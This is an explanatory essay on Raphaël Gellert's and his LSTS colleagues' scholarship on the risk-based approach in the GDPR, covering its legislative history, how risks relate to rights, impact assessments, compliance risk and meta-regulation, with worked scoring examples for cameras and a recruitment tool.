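# Raphaël Gellert and LSTS on the risk-based approach to data protection

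## How risk entered European data protection law, and Gellert's first reading of it (to 2015)

The risk-based approach to data protection is the idea that an organisation's duties towards the people whose data it handles should depend, at least in part, on how much risk it creates for them. The approach appears throughout the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016, and it has applied since May 2018. Lawyers were arguing before 2016 about whether the approach suits a body of law based on individual rights.

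The legal scholar Raphaël Gellert made that argument the subject of his doctorate, which he completed in 2017 at LSTS, the Law, Science, Technology and Society research group of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. LSTS's profile page *Raphael Gellert* also lists him as a co-founder of d.pia.lab, a Brussels laboratory for privacy and data protection impact assessments. He had belonged to LSTS since 2010, according to researchportal.be's *Raphaël Maurice Gellert*, which also lists his research project "A Risk for a Right?" (2015 to 2018). He then held a postdoctoral post at Tilburg University before moving to Radboud University in Nijmegen, where he is now an assistant professor in ICT and private law. He currently researches the digital economy, including dark patterns and unfair online commercial practices, according to Radboud University's page *Dr R.M. Gellert (Raphaël)*.

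### What data protection law does

Data protection law grew out of worries about computers. Pearce (2017), in *Big Data and the Reform of the European Data Protection Framework*, describes three demands behind it: to protect people from harm and abuse, to give them more control over how others used information about them, and to keep data moving freely for economic purposes. The Council of Europe responded with a convention in 1981. European states put it into national law inconsistently, which hampered trade, and the EU followed with its Data Protection Directive in 1995.

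The GDPR keeps the Directive's basic scheme. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, called the data subject. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. It needs a legal ground for the processing, such as consent, and must follow general principles. Under purpose limitation, it must collect data for a specified purpose and may not later use them in a way incompatible with that purpose. Under data minimisation, it may take no more data than the purpose requires. A shop that asks for an address to deliver a parcel may not sell the address to an insurer, and probably should not ask for a date of birth either. Data subjects can ask to see their data and to have errors corrected.

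Article 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights makes the protection of personal data a right of its own, distinct from the right to private life. Böröcz, another LSTS researcher, notes in *Risk to the Right to the Protection of Personal Data* (2016) that the Directive predated the Charter and relied on the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The Charter became binding only with the Lisbon Treaty in 2009. A law may restrict the right to data protection if the restriction respects the essence of the right and is necessary and proportionate. Lawyers are used to applying these tests, none of which requires estimating a probability.

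Risk does. In the sense that matters here, it combines the likelihood of an unwelcome event with the severity of its consequences. The simplest version multiplies the two:

risk = likelihood × severity

By that formula, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harm scored at 1,000 equals the certainty of a harm scored at 1, so the result depends heavily on who does the scoring. The GDPR names both factors but prescribes no formula for combining them. Kloza, D'hulst and Aouadi (2025) point out in *What could possibly go wrong?* that it does not define risk either, so they use the definition in the international standard for risk management, "effect of uncertainty on objectives".

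Measuring a risk is different from deciding what to do about it. A hospital and a patient might agree on how likely a research database is to leak and how much damage a leak would do, and still disagree about whether the research should go ahead. In *We Have Always Managed Risks in Data Protection Law* (2016), Gellert separates the two steps. One first assesses the benefits and harms of a processing operation, and then manages the risk, which means deciding whether to go ahead with the operation.

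### From the 1995 Directive to the GDPR

Risk already had a small place in the Directive, where it was tied to particular duties. Article 17 required a level of security "appropriate to the risks represented by the processing". Article 20 obliged member states to check operations in advance if they were likely to present specific risks to people's rights and freedoms.

In January 2012 the European Commission proposed to replace the Directive with a regulation. Technology had changed, and controllers working across borders faced up to 28 different national laws. The Commission's draft kept the risk-related security duty and added an impact assessment that would require controllers themselves to examine their riskier operations in advance. Parliament and Council then gave risk a larger role. Parliament's version of October 2013 would have required controllers to carry out a risk analysis in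 many different circumstances. A Council draft of 2014 made the controller's general duty to take compliance measures depend on the "likelihood and severity of risk", and it required impact assessments, consultation of the authorities and breach reports only where the risk was high.

Outside the institutions, advocates of "big data", the analysis of very large and varied datasets, wanted to go further. They argued that the law should focus on regulating harmful uses of data rather than its collection. That would have weakened purpose limitation and data minimisation most, since both apply from the moment of collection.

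The national data protection authorities, which then met as the Article 29 Working Party, objected. On 30 May 2014 they adopted a statement meant "to set the record straight", and a month later their chair, Falque-Pierrotin (2014), sent it to the US Department of State for an American inquiry into big data. The authorities did not object to considering risk, which they said was nothing new, citing Articles 17 and 20. They complained that people were presenting the risk-based approach as an alternative to established rights and principles. In their view, those rights and principles apply whatever the level of risk, but compliance measures such as impact assessments, documentation and security may vary. For example, a village choir and a credit bureau must both let people see their files on request, though only the bureau is likely to need an impact assessment.

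The Working Party's statement also settled, at least for the authorities, what a risk assessment should consider. The factors include the nature of the data, the number of people affected, whether they are minors, and the purpose of the processing. The relevant rights are chiefly privacy but may include freedom of speech, freedom of movement and non-discrimination. Adverse effects range from the impact on one person to a general loss of social trust.

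Six months later, the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a policy group at the law firm Hunton & Williams, published the fullest statement of the industry-backed case, *The Role of Risk Management in Data Protection* (2014). The Centre quoted the authorities with approval and agreed with them that risk management "does not alter rights or obligations", which left little stated disagreement between them.

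The two did differ over benefits. The Centre described risk management as a balancing test that weighs the controller's interests and the expected benefits against the harms. The controller avoids or reduces harms that the benefits cannot justify, then accepts and manages the remaining risk. The Working Party held that the controller's interest does not affect the size of the risk to data subjects, and counts only in a separate legal test, when a controller relies on that interest as its ground for processing. One could reconcile the two positions by considering benefits only when deciding what to do about a risk, not when assessing it. But the controller would then be making that decision while receiving the benefits and leaving data subjects with the risk.

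The Centre also acknowledged as a weakness that neither organisations nor regulators had produced an agreed list of the harms that data protection is supposed to prevent. Without one, two competent assessors can disagree about what they are measuring in the same operation.

The authorities' own position is also less clear than it looks. They said that the principles stay the same whatever the risk, and in the next sentence that the principles are "inherently scalable", because words like "adequate" and "necessary" leave room for context. If a low-risk controller may do less to honour a principle, it is hard to say at what point the principle has become weaker. The Directive had even made a right depend on risk, by letting states restrict access to data held for scientific research where there was clearly no risk to the data subject's privacy. Quelle (2017), in *The ‘Risk Revolution’ in EU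 Data Protection Law*, later argued that the risk-based approach conflicts directly with the GDPR's chapter on data subjects' rights, because those rights do not scale with risk.

The negotiators agreed on a final text in December 2015. Efroni, Mischau and colleagues (2019), in *The Concept of “Risk” in the GDPR*, collected the passages in which risk appears, openly or by implication. The main ones, in the text as adopted, are these:

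| Article | What the controller must do | Where risk comes in |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | Take measures to comply with the GDPR and be able to demonstrate compliance | The likelihood and severity of risks help determine which measures are appropriate |
| 25 | Build the data protection principles into its systems from the design stage | Risk counts alongside cost and the state of the art |
| 32 | Keep the data secure (firms that process data on its behalf must do so too) | The level of security must suit the risk |
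| 33 | Report a data breach to the authority, within 72 hours where feasible | No report if the breach is unlikely to result in a risk |
| 34 | Tell the people concerned about the breach | Only if a high risk to them is likely |
| 35 | Carry out a data protection impact assessment before processing starts | Only if a high risk is likely |
| 36 | Consult the authority before processing starts | Only if the assessment indicates a high risk in the absence of mitigating measures |

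The duties in Articles 24, 25 and 32 apply to everyone, and risk affects how much a controller has to do. Risk also determines whether the duties in Articles 33 to 36 arise at all. The final text is stricter on breaches than the Council's 2014 draft, because controllers must notify the authority of breaches that pose an ordinary risk as well as those that pose a high one.

Article 35 requires the most explicit reasoning about risk. According to IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, the controller must at least describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people's rights and freedoms, and set out the measures it will take against them. Authorities do enforce this. Kloza and colleagues mention two Belgian airports fined in 2022 for inadequate impact assessments. Yet Böröcz, who counted 75 occurrences of the word "risk"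 in the GDPR, found no explanation in it of what a risk to a right is or how to assess one.

### Gellert's 2015 article

Gellert published his first answer, *Data protection: a risk regulation?* (2015), in the journal *International Data Privacy Law* while the negotiations were still going on. He argues in three steps, drawing on research about risk and regulation that data protection lawyers had seldom used.

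Gellert's first step is to analyse data protection as a legal framework for regulating risks. This puts it in the same category as the rules on chemicals or industrial plants, where the legislator finds an activity both useful and dangerous and permits it on conditions. Purpose limitation would be one such condition, a bit like a cap on emissions. The classical explanation was informational privacy, meaning that data protection exists so that people keep some control over information about themselves. On that view, risk is a concept imported from business management, and one may reasonably want to reject it.

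The history supports this reading for much of the law, though not obviously for all of it. Fear of harm and abuse was one motive for the early laws, and legislators set conditions on processing instead of banning it because they wanted to keep data flowing. But people also wanted control, and the right to see one's own file applies even where nobody can identify a danger.

In the second step Gellert connects this reading with the risk-based approach of the reform debates. His hypothesis is that the approach rests on a shift from the regulation *of* risk to regulation *through* risk. A rule that forbids incompatible reuse of data regulates a risk: the legislator has judged the danger once, for everybody. A rule that calls for measures appropriate to the risk works differently. Here risk analysis is itself the regulatory tool, and each controller makes the judgement for its own case. (Gellert's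 later work places this second kind of rule under meta-regulation, in which the state oversees how organisations regulate themselves.)

Gellert calls the result "the risk management of everything", a phrase he borrows from Michael Power, a scholar of accounting, and then discusses the main dangers and shortcomings of the approach. In his 2004 pamphlet of that title, Power warned that organisations under pressure to show that they manage risk end up managing the risks to themselves, above all to their reputation, while their professionals become defensive and use paperwork to protect their judgements. In data protection, a controller would worry about fines and bad press while filling in an assessment of other people's rights.

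The other danger is that risk analysis displaces the law's fixed principles. A year later, Gellert described the risk-based approach as replacing principles such as data minimisation and purpose limitation with tools for weighing benefits against harms. That fairly describes what the big data advocates wanted. It fits the Centre's paper less well, and the adopted GDPR less well still, because the GDPR kept the principles and added the risk provisions to them. The worry about self-interested assessment fits the GDPR better, because the controller still carries out the assessment under Article 35.

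In the third and most original step, Gellert reasons that if data protection is a way of regulating risks, it can draw on other ways of regulating them besides cost-benefit management by the controller. He proposes the precautionary principle, which allows protective action before a serious harm is scientifically certain. The principle comes from environmental law, a long-standing interest of his. LSTS lists nanotechnologies and smart electricity grids among his other topics.

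Precaution is attractive because many harms from profiling are slow, diffuse and hard to trace to a single operation. An assessor who cannot quantify them may well record a low risk and let the processing proceed. Under a precautionary rule, the same ignorance could be a reason to hold back, or to make the controller show that the processing is safe.

Gellert calls his answers on how this would work "tentative", and the article is better read as raising the option than as designing a procedure. A working rule would have to specify how serious a suspected harm must be and how much evidence of it is enough. It would also have to deal with the standard objection from environmental policy that precaution harms people too. For example, a hospital barred from linking its records may miss a dangerous side effect of a drug. Like precautionary measures, Articles 35 and 36 of the GDPR apply before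 processing starts. But the trigger is processing "likely to result in a high risk", which gives little help to a controller who has no idea how likely the harm is.

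## Two analyses of 2016: what a "risk to a right" could mean

The "rights and freedoms" in Article 35 raise a more basic difficulty than how likely a harm must be, because it is odd to speak of putting a right at risk. A right is a legal claim that other people either respect or infringe, unlike a database, which can leak, or a bank balance, which can shrink.

In *A risk to a right?* (2016), van Dijk, Gellert and Rommetveit tried to work out from the draft regulation what the phrase could mean. Niels van Dijk was Gellert's colleague at LSTS, and Kjetil Rommetveit worked at a University of Bergen centre that studies the sciences and humanities. The article was part of "A Risk for a Right?", a project funded by the Research Foundation – Flanders (FWO). According to VUB, the Brussels university that houses LSTS, the plan was to map how different sectors relate risks to rights and then apply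 the map to smart electricity grids.

### Why joining the two words may change both

Gellert and van Dijk (2016) contrast law and risk management in terms of time and knowledge in *Inroads into DPIA Methodologies*, their slides for a talk in Brno that November. Law applies legal concepts after someone alleges a breach, while risk management uses probabilities to try to deal with possible futures.

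Suppose an employer secretly reads an employee's private emails and never acts on them. A court can find that the reading itself breached her rights. A risk manager asks what harm will follow and how probable it is, and may well conclude that any harm would be minor and unlikely. The operation then gets a low score, and the right becomes something an employer may infringe a little if the consequences are mild. The meaning of risk changes too. If the assessor has to count the infringement itself as a harm, the severity of the risk depends on a legal judgement, which data on past incidents cannot supply. Van Dijk and his co-authors warned that merging risks and rights could change the meaning of both into "something hardly predictable".

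An assessment made in advance may still protect many people who would otherwise get nothing, because courts act late and most people whose data a company misuses never sue. The three authors therefore did not reject assessment. They wanted to know which way of combining risk and right it should follow.

### Five relations between risk and right

In an earlier conference abstract, Gellert, Rommetveit and van Dijk (2014) named three possible relations between risks and rights: risks or rights, rights as risks, and risks within rights. The Brno slides list five and link each to an institution.

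| Relation | Institution | What risk is there | What the right is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk or right | Government | A numerical probability | A weight on the other side of the balance |
| Right at risk | Civil society | An uncertain, perceived threat | A moral right, social value or collective good |
| Right as risk | Business | A numerical probability | One more risk to the organisation |
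| Risk within right | Courts | Evidence that the parties can contest | An individual claim, weighed by proportionality |
| Risk to a right | The impact assessment, in an improved form | Contestable evidence together with perceived threats | An individual claim and a social value, with fair procedure |

Smart meters illustrate these differences. A meter that reports electricity use every few minutes also reveals when a household gets up, goes out and goes to bed. A government might weigh the household's privacy against the danger of blackouts. Campaigners would call the privacy of the home a value under threat, whether or not anyone can measure the threat. The electricity company would see the same privacy rights as a possible source of fines or bad publicity. A judge would ask how good the evidence on both sides is and whether the intrusion is proportionate to what it achieves.

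Gellert and van Dijk's main complaint about existing data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) is that they fall in the business row. They argued that an organisation that treats rights as risks manages the public as a public relations problem. Böröcz, who borrowed the category, was less concerned. He argued that reducing the data subject's risk often reduces the controller's too, since a controller that protects people is less likely to be fined. That is true, but it doesn't work in reverse. The electricity company can reduce its own risk with insurance or a longer privacy notice without reducing the household's.

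### What environmental governance and the courts could teach

Environmental regulators had argued about risk assessment for decades before data protection lawyers took it up. The 2014 abstract draws three questions from that experience, and the result of an assessment depends on who gets to answer them: what kind of knowledge an assessment should use, who may take part, and which methods and principles they should follow.

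On knowledge, the Brno slides criticise existing methods for a "pretence at objectivity". They cite Brian Wynne, a sociologist of science, who wrote in 1992 that evidence from nature does not fully determine a risk, because someone must first choose which parameters matter. In a DPIA, the assessor makes this choice early, when setting the criteria for which events to fear, whose harm counts, how to measure it and how much risk is tolerable. Anything the assessor leaves out at that stage is missing from the rest of the assessment, however carefully it is done.

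Their main example is a 2012 method from the CNIL, the French data protection authority. The method borrowed its model of threats from information security, where attackers with certain capabilities exploit weaknesses in equipment. It also made severity depend partly on how easily the data identify someone. This suits a stolen customer file much better than online profiling, where an advertiser can single out a browser and treat its user worse than others without learning a name. Profiling also involves no attacker, because the danger comes from the controller doing what it planned to do.

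The slides distinguish the people affected by the processing from the wider public concerned about it, and raise the question of whether both should have a say. Article 35 requires controllers to seek the views of data subjects or their representatives only "where appropriate". According to the Brussels Privacy Hub's record of a workshop where Gellert and van Dijk led the discussion, participants had trouble saying who the relevant public was. The people in a data broker's files can be harder to identify as a group than a factory's neighbours, because they may have nothing else in common.

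Gellert and van Dijk acknowledged another limit to the comparison. Ecosystems are chaotic and only partly predictable, so environmental assessors often don't know what a new technology will do. Data protection law leaves less room for uncertainty because it spells out many violations in advance as rules and obligations, though they thought privacy was more open-ended. The environmental analogy therefore helps most with effects beyond the GDPR's rules, such as a gradual loss of privacy at home, and least with questions those rules cover, such as whether a shop has kept its recordings too long.

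They took from the courts the idea that risk should be treated as evidence. The usual DPIA is a risk management exercise in which the law is one of the things to manage. They wanted the reverse, with the assessment working as a "court of upstream adjudication" where the parties can contest estimates of risk under a fair procedure before the processing begins.

Courts also generally demand more proof to convict someone of a crime than to award damages. Gellert and van Dijk suggested that a DPIA could likewise vary the level of proof it requires, depending on the severity of the suspected harm, the benefits claimed, the alternatives available and the consequences of being wrong. The level might also differ between sensitive and anonymous data. If a shop could count its visitors with a simple light beam, fairly weak evidence that tracking their phones harms them might be enough to rule out the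 tracking. This suggestion partly fills the gap in Gellert's 2015 case for precaution, though it doesn't set the levels of proof.

One weakness of the analogy is that a court has a judge, whereas under Article 35 the controller assesses itself, so better evidence rules help only if someone other than the controller can enforce them.

Case law could also supply a fuller list of harms. The slides mention emotional and reputational injuries, drawn from American privacy law, and lost job prospects and social stigma, drawn from the European Court of Human Rights. They also mention the psychological effect of surveillance, which the EU's Court of Justice considered in its 2014 *Digital Rights Ireland* judgment on the mass retention of telephone and internet records.

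The best-known claim in *A risk to a right?* is that introducing DPIAs in their current form "might itself pose a risk" to privacy and data protection. A controller could score its own plans on a five-point scale, get a low number and hold a document that looks like scientific proof that the processing is harmless. A busy regulator may then defer to it. This was a prediction, made before anyone had carried out an assessment under Article 35, and the evidence for it came from earlier methods. Some of that evidence came from the authors' own circle. In *Assessing the European approach to privacy and data protection in smart grids*, Kloza, van Dijk and de Hert (2015) had judged the EU's assessment framework for smart grids "a missed opportunity". In the policy brief *Data protection impact assessments in the European Union*, Kloza, van Dijk and colleagues (2017), including Gellert and Böröcz,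 recommended ways for the EU to supplement the new duty.

### Gellert's two balancing tests

Gellert was much less alarmed in his own 2016 article, *We Have Always Managed Risks in Data Protection Law*. He found the risk-based and rights-based approaches "much more similar than is currently acknowledged", although supporters of the risk-based approach had hailed it as the opposite of the rights-based one. He argued that both manage the risks of data processing through two balancing tests. Measures to reduce the risk, which lawyers call safeguards, come in with the second test.

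Suppose a shop wants to install cameras because of theft. In the first test, it decides whether to film at all by weighing the value of preventing theft against the intrusion on customers and staff. If the shop loses two bottles of shampoo a month and could lock the shampoo in a cabinet, the cameras probably fail. If they pass, the second test is about how to film. The shop can point the cameras at the shelves, record no sound, put up a sign and delete the footage after a few days. It then weighs the remaining intrusion against the purpose.

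A lawyer would run the tests with the GDPR's own concepts. The shop needs a legal ground, most likely its legitimate interests, which count only if the interests or rights of the people filmed do not override them. Data minimisation, storage limits and the duty to inform people are the safeguards. A risk manager would instead estimate how much theft the cameras would prevent and what harm they might do, and add protective measures until the remaining risk was acceptable. The industry-backed Centre for Information Policy Leadership had likewise insisted that mitigating measures should be part of the balancing.

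The manager and the lawyer may reach the same result. Suppose the manager scores the likelihood of filming staff on their breaks at 4 out of 5 and the severity at 3, and multiplies them to get 12. Turning one camera away cuts the likelihood to 1 and the score to 3. The lawyer would ask for the same change under data minimisation, without scoring the risk.

Gellert distinguishes the two approaches by when the balance is struck and for whom. The rights-based approach manages risks "from the outset once and for all", while the risk-based approach tailors the answer to the context. A legislator who bans cameras in fitting rooms settles the matter for every shop. If each shop makes its own assessment, one with heavy losses might persuade itself that blurred images and good encryption make such cameras acceptable. Fixed rules also have a drawback, since a corner shop must honour the same rights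 as a department store.

"Once and for all" overstates the contrast somewhat. The legitimate interests ground and proportionality both require somebody to weigh the interests in each case. The legislator settles in advance that controllers must pass these tests and respect certain minimum safeguards, but the result for a particular camera may remain open until a court rules on it.

### Where the two analyses pull apart

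Gellert wrote or co-wrote both articles, but they differ on how rights relate to risks. The joint article treats rights and risks as products of different worlds and raises concerns about what happens to rights when they become risks. Gellert's solo article implies that these worlds were never so separate. If data protection law has always weighed benefits against harms, the risk-based approach cannot have introduced that weighing.

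The Brno slides suggest that "balancing" means different things in the two settings. They describe the right in government hands as a "mechanically" balanced weight and the right in court as a "proportionally mediated" one. Böröcz quotes a similar point that the data protection authorities made in 2014, that the legitimate interests test is more than weighing "two easily quantifiable and comparable weights". Before a judge, an employee of the shop can explain why a camera above her workplace bothers her, and the shop must give reasons, whereas the manager's spreadsheet represents her only as a score of 3.

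So Gellert is right that the two approaches go through similar steps, and his article is a good answer to anyone who thinks rights-based law involves no weighing. But it does not show that the two approaches protect people equally well, because that also depends on who does the weighing and who can challenge the result. Lawyers went on debating the balancing model. *On Risk, Balancing, and Data Protection* (Gellert, 2017) replied to Bart van der Sloot of Tilburg University, who continued the discussion in the same issue with *Ten Questions about Balancing* (van der Sloot, 2017).

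### Böröcz's definition

Gellert's LSTS colleague István Böröcz tried to supply the definition that the GDPR lacks, in an article printed directly before Gellert's in the same journal. He took his method from Hermagoras, a Greek rhetorician of the second century BC, who broke a case down into circumstances such as who, what, when and why. (Böröcz drops "where" as irrelevant.)

Böröcz starts from the Charter, under which processing someone's data limits a fundamental right, lawfully or not. He defines a risk to a right as an activity connected with the exercise of that right which might limit it. A risk to the right to data protection is then any processing of personal data, or connected activity, which might constitute a lawful or unlawful limitation of that right. This definition is strange because it names an activity, where most definitions of risk name a possible event and its consequences,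 and because it covers legal processing. If all processing limits the right, as he assumes, assessing the likelihood of a limitation also adds little.

He is more persuasive on severity. He argues that because the GDPR sets out when processing is lawful, severity for this right has only two grades, violation of the rules or compliance with them. A DPIA that looks only at data protection therefore becomes a "compliance-check", and "high risk" plays no part in evaluating the operation. Gellert soon developed the link between risk and compliance in his own way. Participants at the Brussels workshop also agreed that DPIAs were limited to GDPR compliance, and could not see how that fitted with assessing risks to rights.

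The two-grade scale cannot rank violations. A shop that answers a request for footage a week late and a clinic that publishes its patients' HIV results have both broken the law, but an assessor with a limited budget needs to know which violation to prevent first. Böröcz wanted controllers to look beyond compliance, and proposed a separate, comprehensive assessment of every affected right as well as ethical and technical questions. For uncertain risks, he recommended precaution, with the assessor assuming the worst possible outcome. Taken literally, that would stop much ordinary processing, although he also accepted that the aim is to reduce risk, since nobody can avoid it completely.

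### Risk as a "non-objective" phenomenon

Kloza and colleagues reported in 2025 that real assessments still contained imprecisely stated risks, faulty evaluation and muddled concepts. Van Dijk had returned to the subject in 2024 with a new project, which runs until 2027. It has public funding from Belgium and Poland and a partner team at the University of Białystok.

LSTS's *Risk as a subjective phenomenon* describes the problem as an "illusion of scientific evidence" and gives two causes. Experts usually assess risks behind closed doors, with tools that work poorly when nobody knows the consequences or their likelihood. Experts are also prone to the same mental shortcuts and biases as everyone else. The researchers plan to identify these biases in DPIAs through behavioural experiments and interviews, and to look for useful legal devices in criminal and environmental law. The experiments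 and interviews could provide evidence of how assessors reach their scores, which the 2016 articles lacked. For example, researchers could give two groups of experts the same camera plan, after one group has read about a data leak, and compare their scores. A large difference would show that the scores are less objective than they appear.

The project connects directly with the earlier work. According to d.pia.lab's *Non-objective risk to a right seminars*, Gellert opened the project's seminar series in March 2024, and van Dijk followed in May with a talk called "A Risk to a Right".

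Its stated aim of "debiasing" risk is in tension with its title, however. Correcting a bias requires some idea of the right answer, and Wynne had earlier argued that part of that answer depends on choices about what matters. Training might stop an assessor from overrating a danger because it was recently in the news, but it cannot settle how much a shop worker's discomfort under a camera should weigh against stolen shampoo. For that question, the 2016 proposal to let the worker contest the assessment still looks more promising.

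## What a controller should assess: compliance risk and the 2020 book

The wording of Article 35 is confusing about what a controller should assess. A high risk to people's "rights and freedoms" triggers the assessment, but the controller must then assess the impact "on the protection of personal data". The first phrase covers fundamental rights in general, while the second sounds more like the GDPR itself.

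In *Why the GDPR Risk-Based Approach is About Compliance Risk* (2017), Gellert credits Claudia Quelle, a data protection scholar at Tilburg, with noticing the mismatch two years earlier. If following the GDPR is enough to protect people's rights, the assessment is just a renamed compliance check. But the GDPR doesn't specify what protecting rights involves if it is something different, or what it adds to ordinary compliance.

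### Non-compliance as the event

Gellert argues that the risk in the GDPR is a compliance risk. The controller estimates how likely its processing is to breach the GDPR and how severe any breach would be, rather than how likely the processing is to violate someone's fundamental rights.

Risk managers usually separate the source of a risk from the event they fear and the consequences of that event. At a chemical plant, these might be a corroded valve, a leak and a poisoned river. In Gellert's scheme, the event is non-compliance and the consequence is the resulting violation of people's rights. For example, a clinic with no deletion schedule (the source) keeps records longer than the law allows (the event), and a patient later loses a job because of an old diagnosis (the consequence). The clinic has to consider that consequence when deciding whether to go ahead with the processing.

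Recital 84, one of the introductory passages that guide the reading of the GDPR, gives Gellert's reading some support by presenting the impact assessment as a way "to enhance compliance". His reading also fits the position the data protection authorities took in 2014. Gellert thought it kept the best of both approaches, because the principles hold in every case and the controller must still think about people's other rights.

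He developed the argument in *Understanding the notion of risk in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2018), summing up the relation as "the lower the compliance the higher the consequences" for data subjects' rights. He acknowledged that this directly contradicts those who want to keep compliance and risk strictly apart. He also concluded that the GDPR's definition of risk is "somewhat irrelevant" because the method matters more.

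"The lower the compliance the higher the consequences" is too simple as a general rule. The EU's Court of Justice has held that an infringement of the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation, as Kloza and colleagues note, and the claimant must have suffered actual damage from it. So some breaches have no consequences of that kind. The case law still fits Gellert's basic structure quite well, since it distinguishes the infringement from the damage it causes.

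### Scoring a recruitment tool

A risk score can depend heavily on which event the controller assesses, as an example with invented figures shows. A supermarket chain wants software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. Recruiters will interview the top ten and reject the rest without reading their CVs. The careers page mentions only "digital tools". The chain scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 4, multiplies the two scores, and does not launch any system that scores 8 or more.

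Suppose the chain first assesses the risk to rights directly. The event it considers is a good applicant losing an interview because of age or ethnic origin. It scores the likelihood at 2 because the supplier's trials found only small differences between groups, and the severity at 3 because losing a chance of a job is serious but most applicants can try elsewhere. The result is 6, and the chain starts using the tool.

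The chain then assesses compliance risk. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. Nobody at the chain looks at the rejected applications, and the notice on the careers page is probably too vague, so the chain scores the likelihood of non-compliance at 4. It again scores the consequence at 3, because people lose an interview without an explanation or anyone to complain to. Multiplying the two scores gives 12, so the chain must first rewrite the notice and have recruiters read the rejected applications, with the power to overrule the ranking.

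Compliance risk can also be the less strict test. A rival chain might already do all this but use software that marks people down for gaps in employment, which mostly affects women who stayed at home with children.

| Tool | Direct risk to rights | Compliance risk |
|---|---|---|
| First chain: nobody reads the rejected applications | 2 × 3 = 6: launch | 4 × 3 = 12: change it first |
| Rival chain: review and notice in place, but career gaps count against applicants | 3 × 3 = 9: change it first | 1 × 3 = 3: launch |

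Gellert could reply that the rival has misjudged its compliance. The GDPR requires fair processing, and its recital 71 calls on controllers to prevent discriminatory effects when they profile people. A ranking that penalises mothers may well be unfair. If it is, the 1 should be a 3 and both methods give 9.

I think this reply works, but it changes the order of the steps. The rival has to examine how its ranking affects applicants' rights before it can score compliance, because otherwise it cannot tell whether the ranking is fair. Gellert came close to accepting this in 2017, when he wrote that dealing with possible violations of rights helps to determine "in practice" what compliance means.

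The first chain's score of 4 is also odd. If the chain is certain that its tool breaks Article 22, it may not use the tool, however mild the consequences. Yet with a severity of 1, the product would be 4, and the house rule would allow the breach. Yeung and Bygrave (2021), in *Demystifying the modernized European data protection regime*, avoid this problem by setting clear violations aside. In their view, a home assistant that records a family's every conversation to target advertising is unlawful, and no assessment can make it lawful. Article 35 then mainly concerns borderline cases, in which the controller assesses how likely and how severe a violation of fundamental rights would be and adopts stricter safeguards as the risk rises.

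That is a direct risk to rights, so their reading competes with Gellert's. But his works best in the same cases, where it is uncertain whether processing is "necessary" or "fair", or where a sound procedure may fail in practice, for example because recruiters who can overrule a ranking never do so.

### From command and control to meta-regulation

*The Risk-Based Approach to Data Protection* (Gellert, 2020) gives the compliance reading a theory. It no longer treats rights and risk as opposites, and analyses data protection law as a series of models of regulation. Under each model, someone has to set standards, monitor what organisations do and correct their behaviour, but the models differ in who does this.

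Gellert describes the 1995 Directive as command and control, in which the state sets specific rules and punishes breaches. This model assumes that the threat of punishment deters, that the legislator has picked rules that will produce the desired result, and that controllers know how to apply them. In the book, Gellert argues that data protection had problems on all three points. One of his examples is the old duty to notify the authorities of processing, which a company could meet without protecting anyone and which he counts as inefficient.

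Meta-regulation relies on supervised self-regulation. The regulator and the company are supposed to discuss what works, and the company has to recast its activities as risks to manage. In the full version, companies would also set the standards. Our supermarket might then decide that it need not limit what it collects about applicants, as long as it protects the data well.

Tomíšek (2022), a Czech lawyer, explains in the review *Gellert, R.: The Risk-Based Approach to Data Protection* that the GDPR lets controllers choose how to apply its principles but not whether to apply them. This is Gellert's best argument for compliance risk. If controllers set the standards themselves, they would have to assess what he calls a "data protection risk". Because the legislator has already set the standards, controllers instead manage the risk of failing to meet them.

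The argument assumes that one can separate setting a standard from applying it. Yeung and Bygrave doubt this, at least by implication, since they describe the GDPR as relying heavily on regulated organisations to help set standards. Each description is right about some of the GDPR's provisions. The supermarket has no say in whether applicants may see their data, but where it has to take "appropriate" measures, it partly sets the standard while meeting it.

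Gellert did not see the fixed principles as a defect, because a fundamental right may need a minimum standard that applies to everyone. But he thought lawyers should examine whether each principle is as universal as it looks.

### Controllers' competence and the lesson of finance

In the book, Gellert is also sceptical about risk management itself. He repeats the 2016 criticism that scoring is partly subjective, which also applies to compliance risk because the supermarket's score of 4 is a judgement.

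Gellert questions the assumption that controllers are always best placed to assess the risks of their own processing. Tomíšek, drawing on practice, agrees that many have neither the expertise nor the money to do so. Yeung and Bygrave add that private organisations seldom have much experience with fundamental rights, because the main human rights instruments mostly bind states. They also cite reports that some companies, unsure of the criteria, assess all their processing, which defeats the purpose of focusing on high risks.

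Compliance risk has the practical advantage of being easier to assess. A supermarket's lawyer, for example, can judge whether a privacy notice contains the required information more easily than whether a ranking threatens human dignity.

The book also warns that financial regulators applied and enforced this kind of approach too liberally, with bad results. Yeung and Bygrave, drawing on the financial regulation scholar Julia Black, explain that meta-regulation assumed firms wanted what the regulator wanted and were competent to run their own controls. The 2008 crisis showed that neither assumption was safe. The incentives may be worse in data protection. A bank that misjudges its risks can ruin itself, but when a supermarket misjudges the risks of a ranking tool, the applicants suffer most of the harm unless an authority notices.

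Gellert nevertheless ends by suggesting that the rights-based and risk-based approaches may differ little in practice, and that the real difference may lie in the ideas behind them. This follows from the book's view that law, regulation and risk management all involve proportionality, which extends his 2016 argument about two balancing tests. The example of the rival chain supports his suggestion if the assessor takes fairness seriously, because both methods then give 9, but an assessor who hurriedly ticks off the notice and the human review still gets 3.

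### Who decides what compliance means

Quelle argues that it is impossible to make controllers calibrate compliance measures to risk while maintaining that their legal obligations stay the same. Controllers may improve on the legislator's rules, but they may also second-guess whether a rule is worth applying in a given case. In *Enhancing Compliance under the General Data Protection Regulation*, a republished version of the argument, Quelle (2018) says that controllers end up formulating "compliance 2.0". She still thinks the risk-based approach could protect people's rights in substance, and not just formally, if controllers apply it well.

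Her objection is awkward for Gellert because it concerns the event he wants controllers to assess. If the supermarket decides that a recruiter's two-second glance counts as human review, its score for likelihood of non-compliance drops from 4 to 1, but nothing changes for the applicants. Gellert can answer that the controller's decision is not final, since it must be able to demonstrate compliance to an authority, and courts can overrule them both. That is a good answer for assessments that an authority reads, but controllers don't have to publish their assessments, so outsiders will rarely be able to challenge the ones no authority reads.

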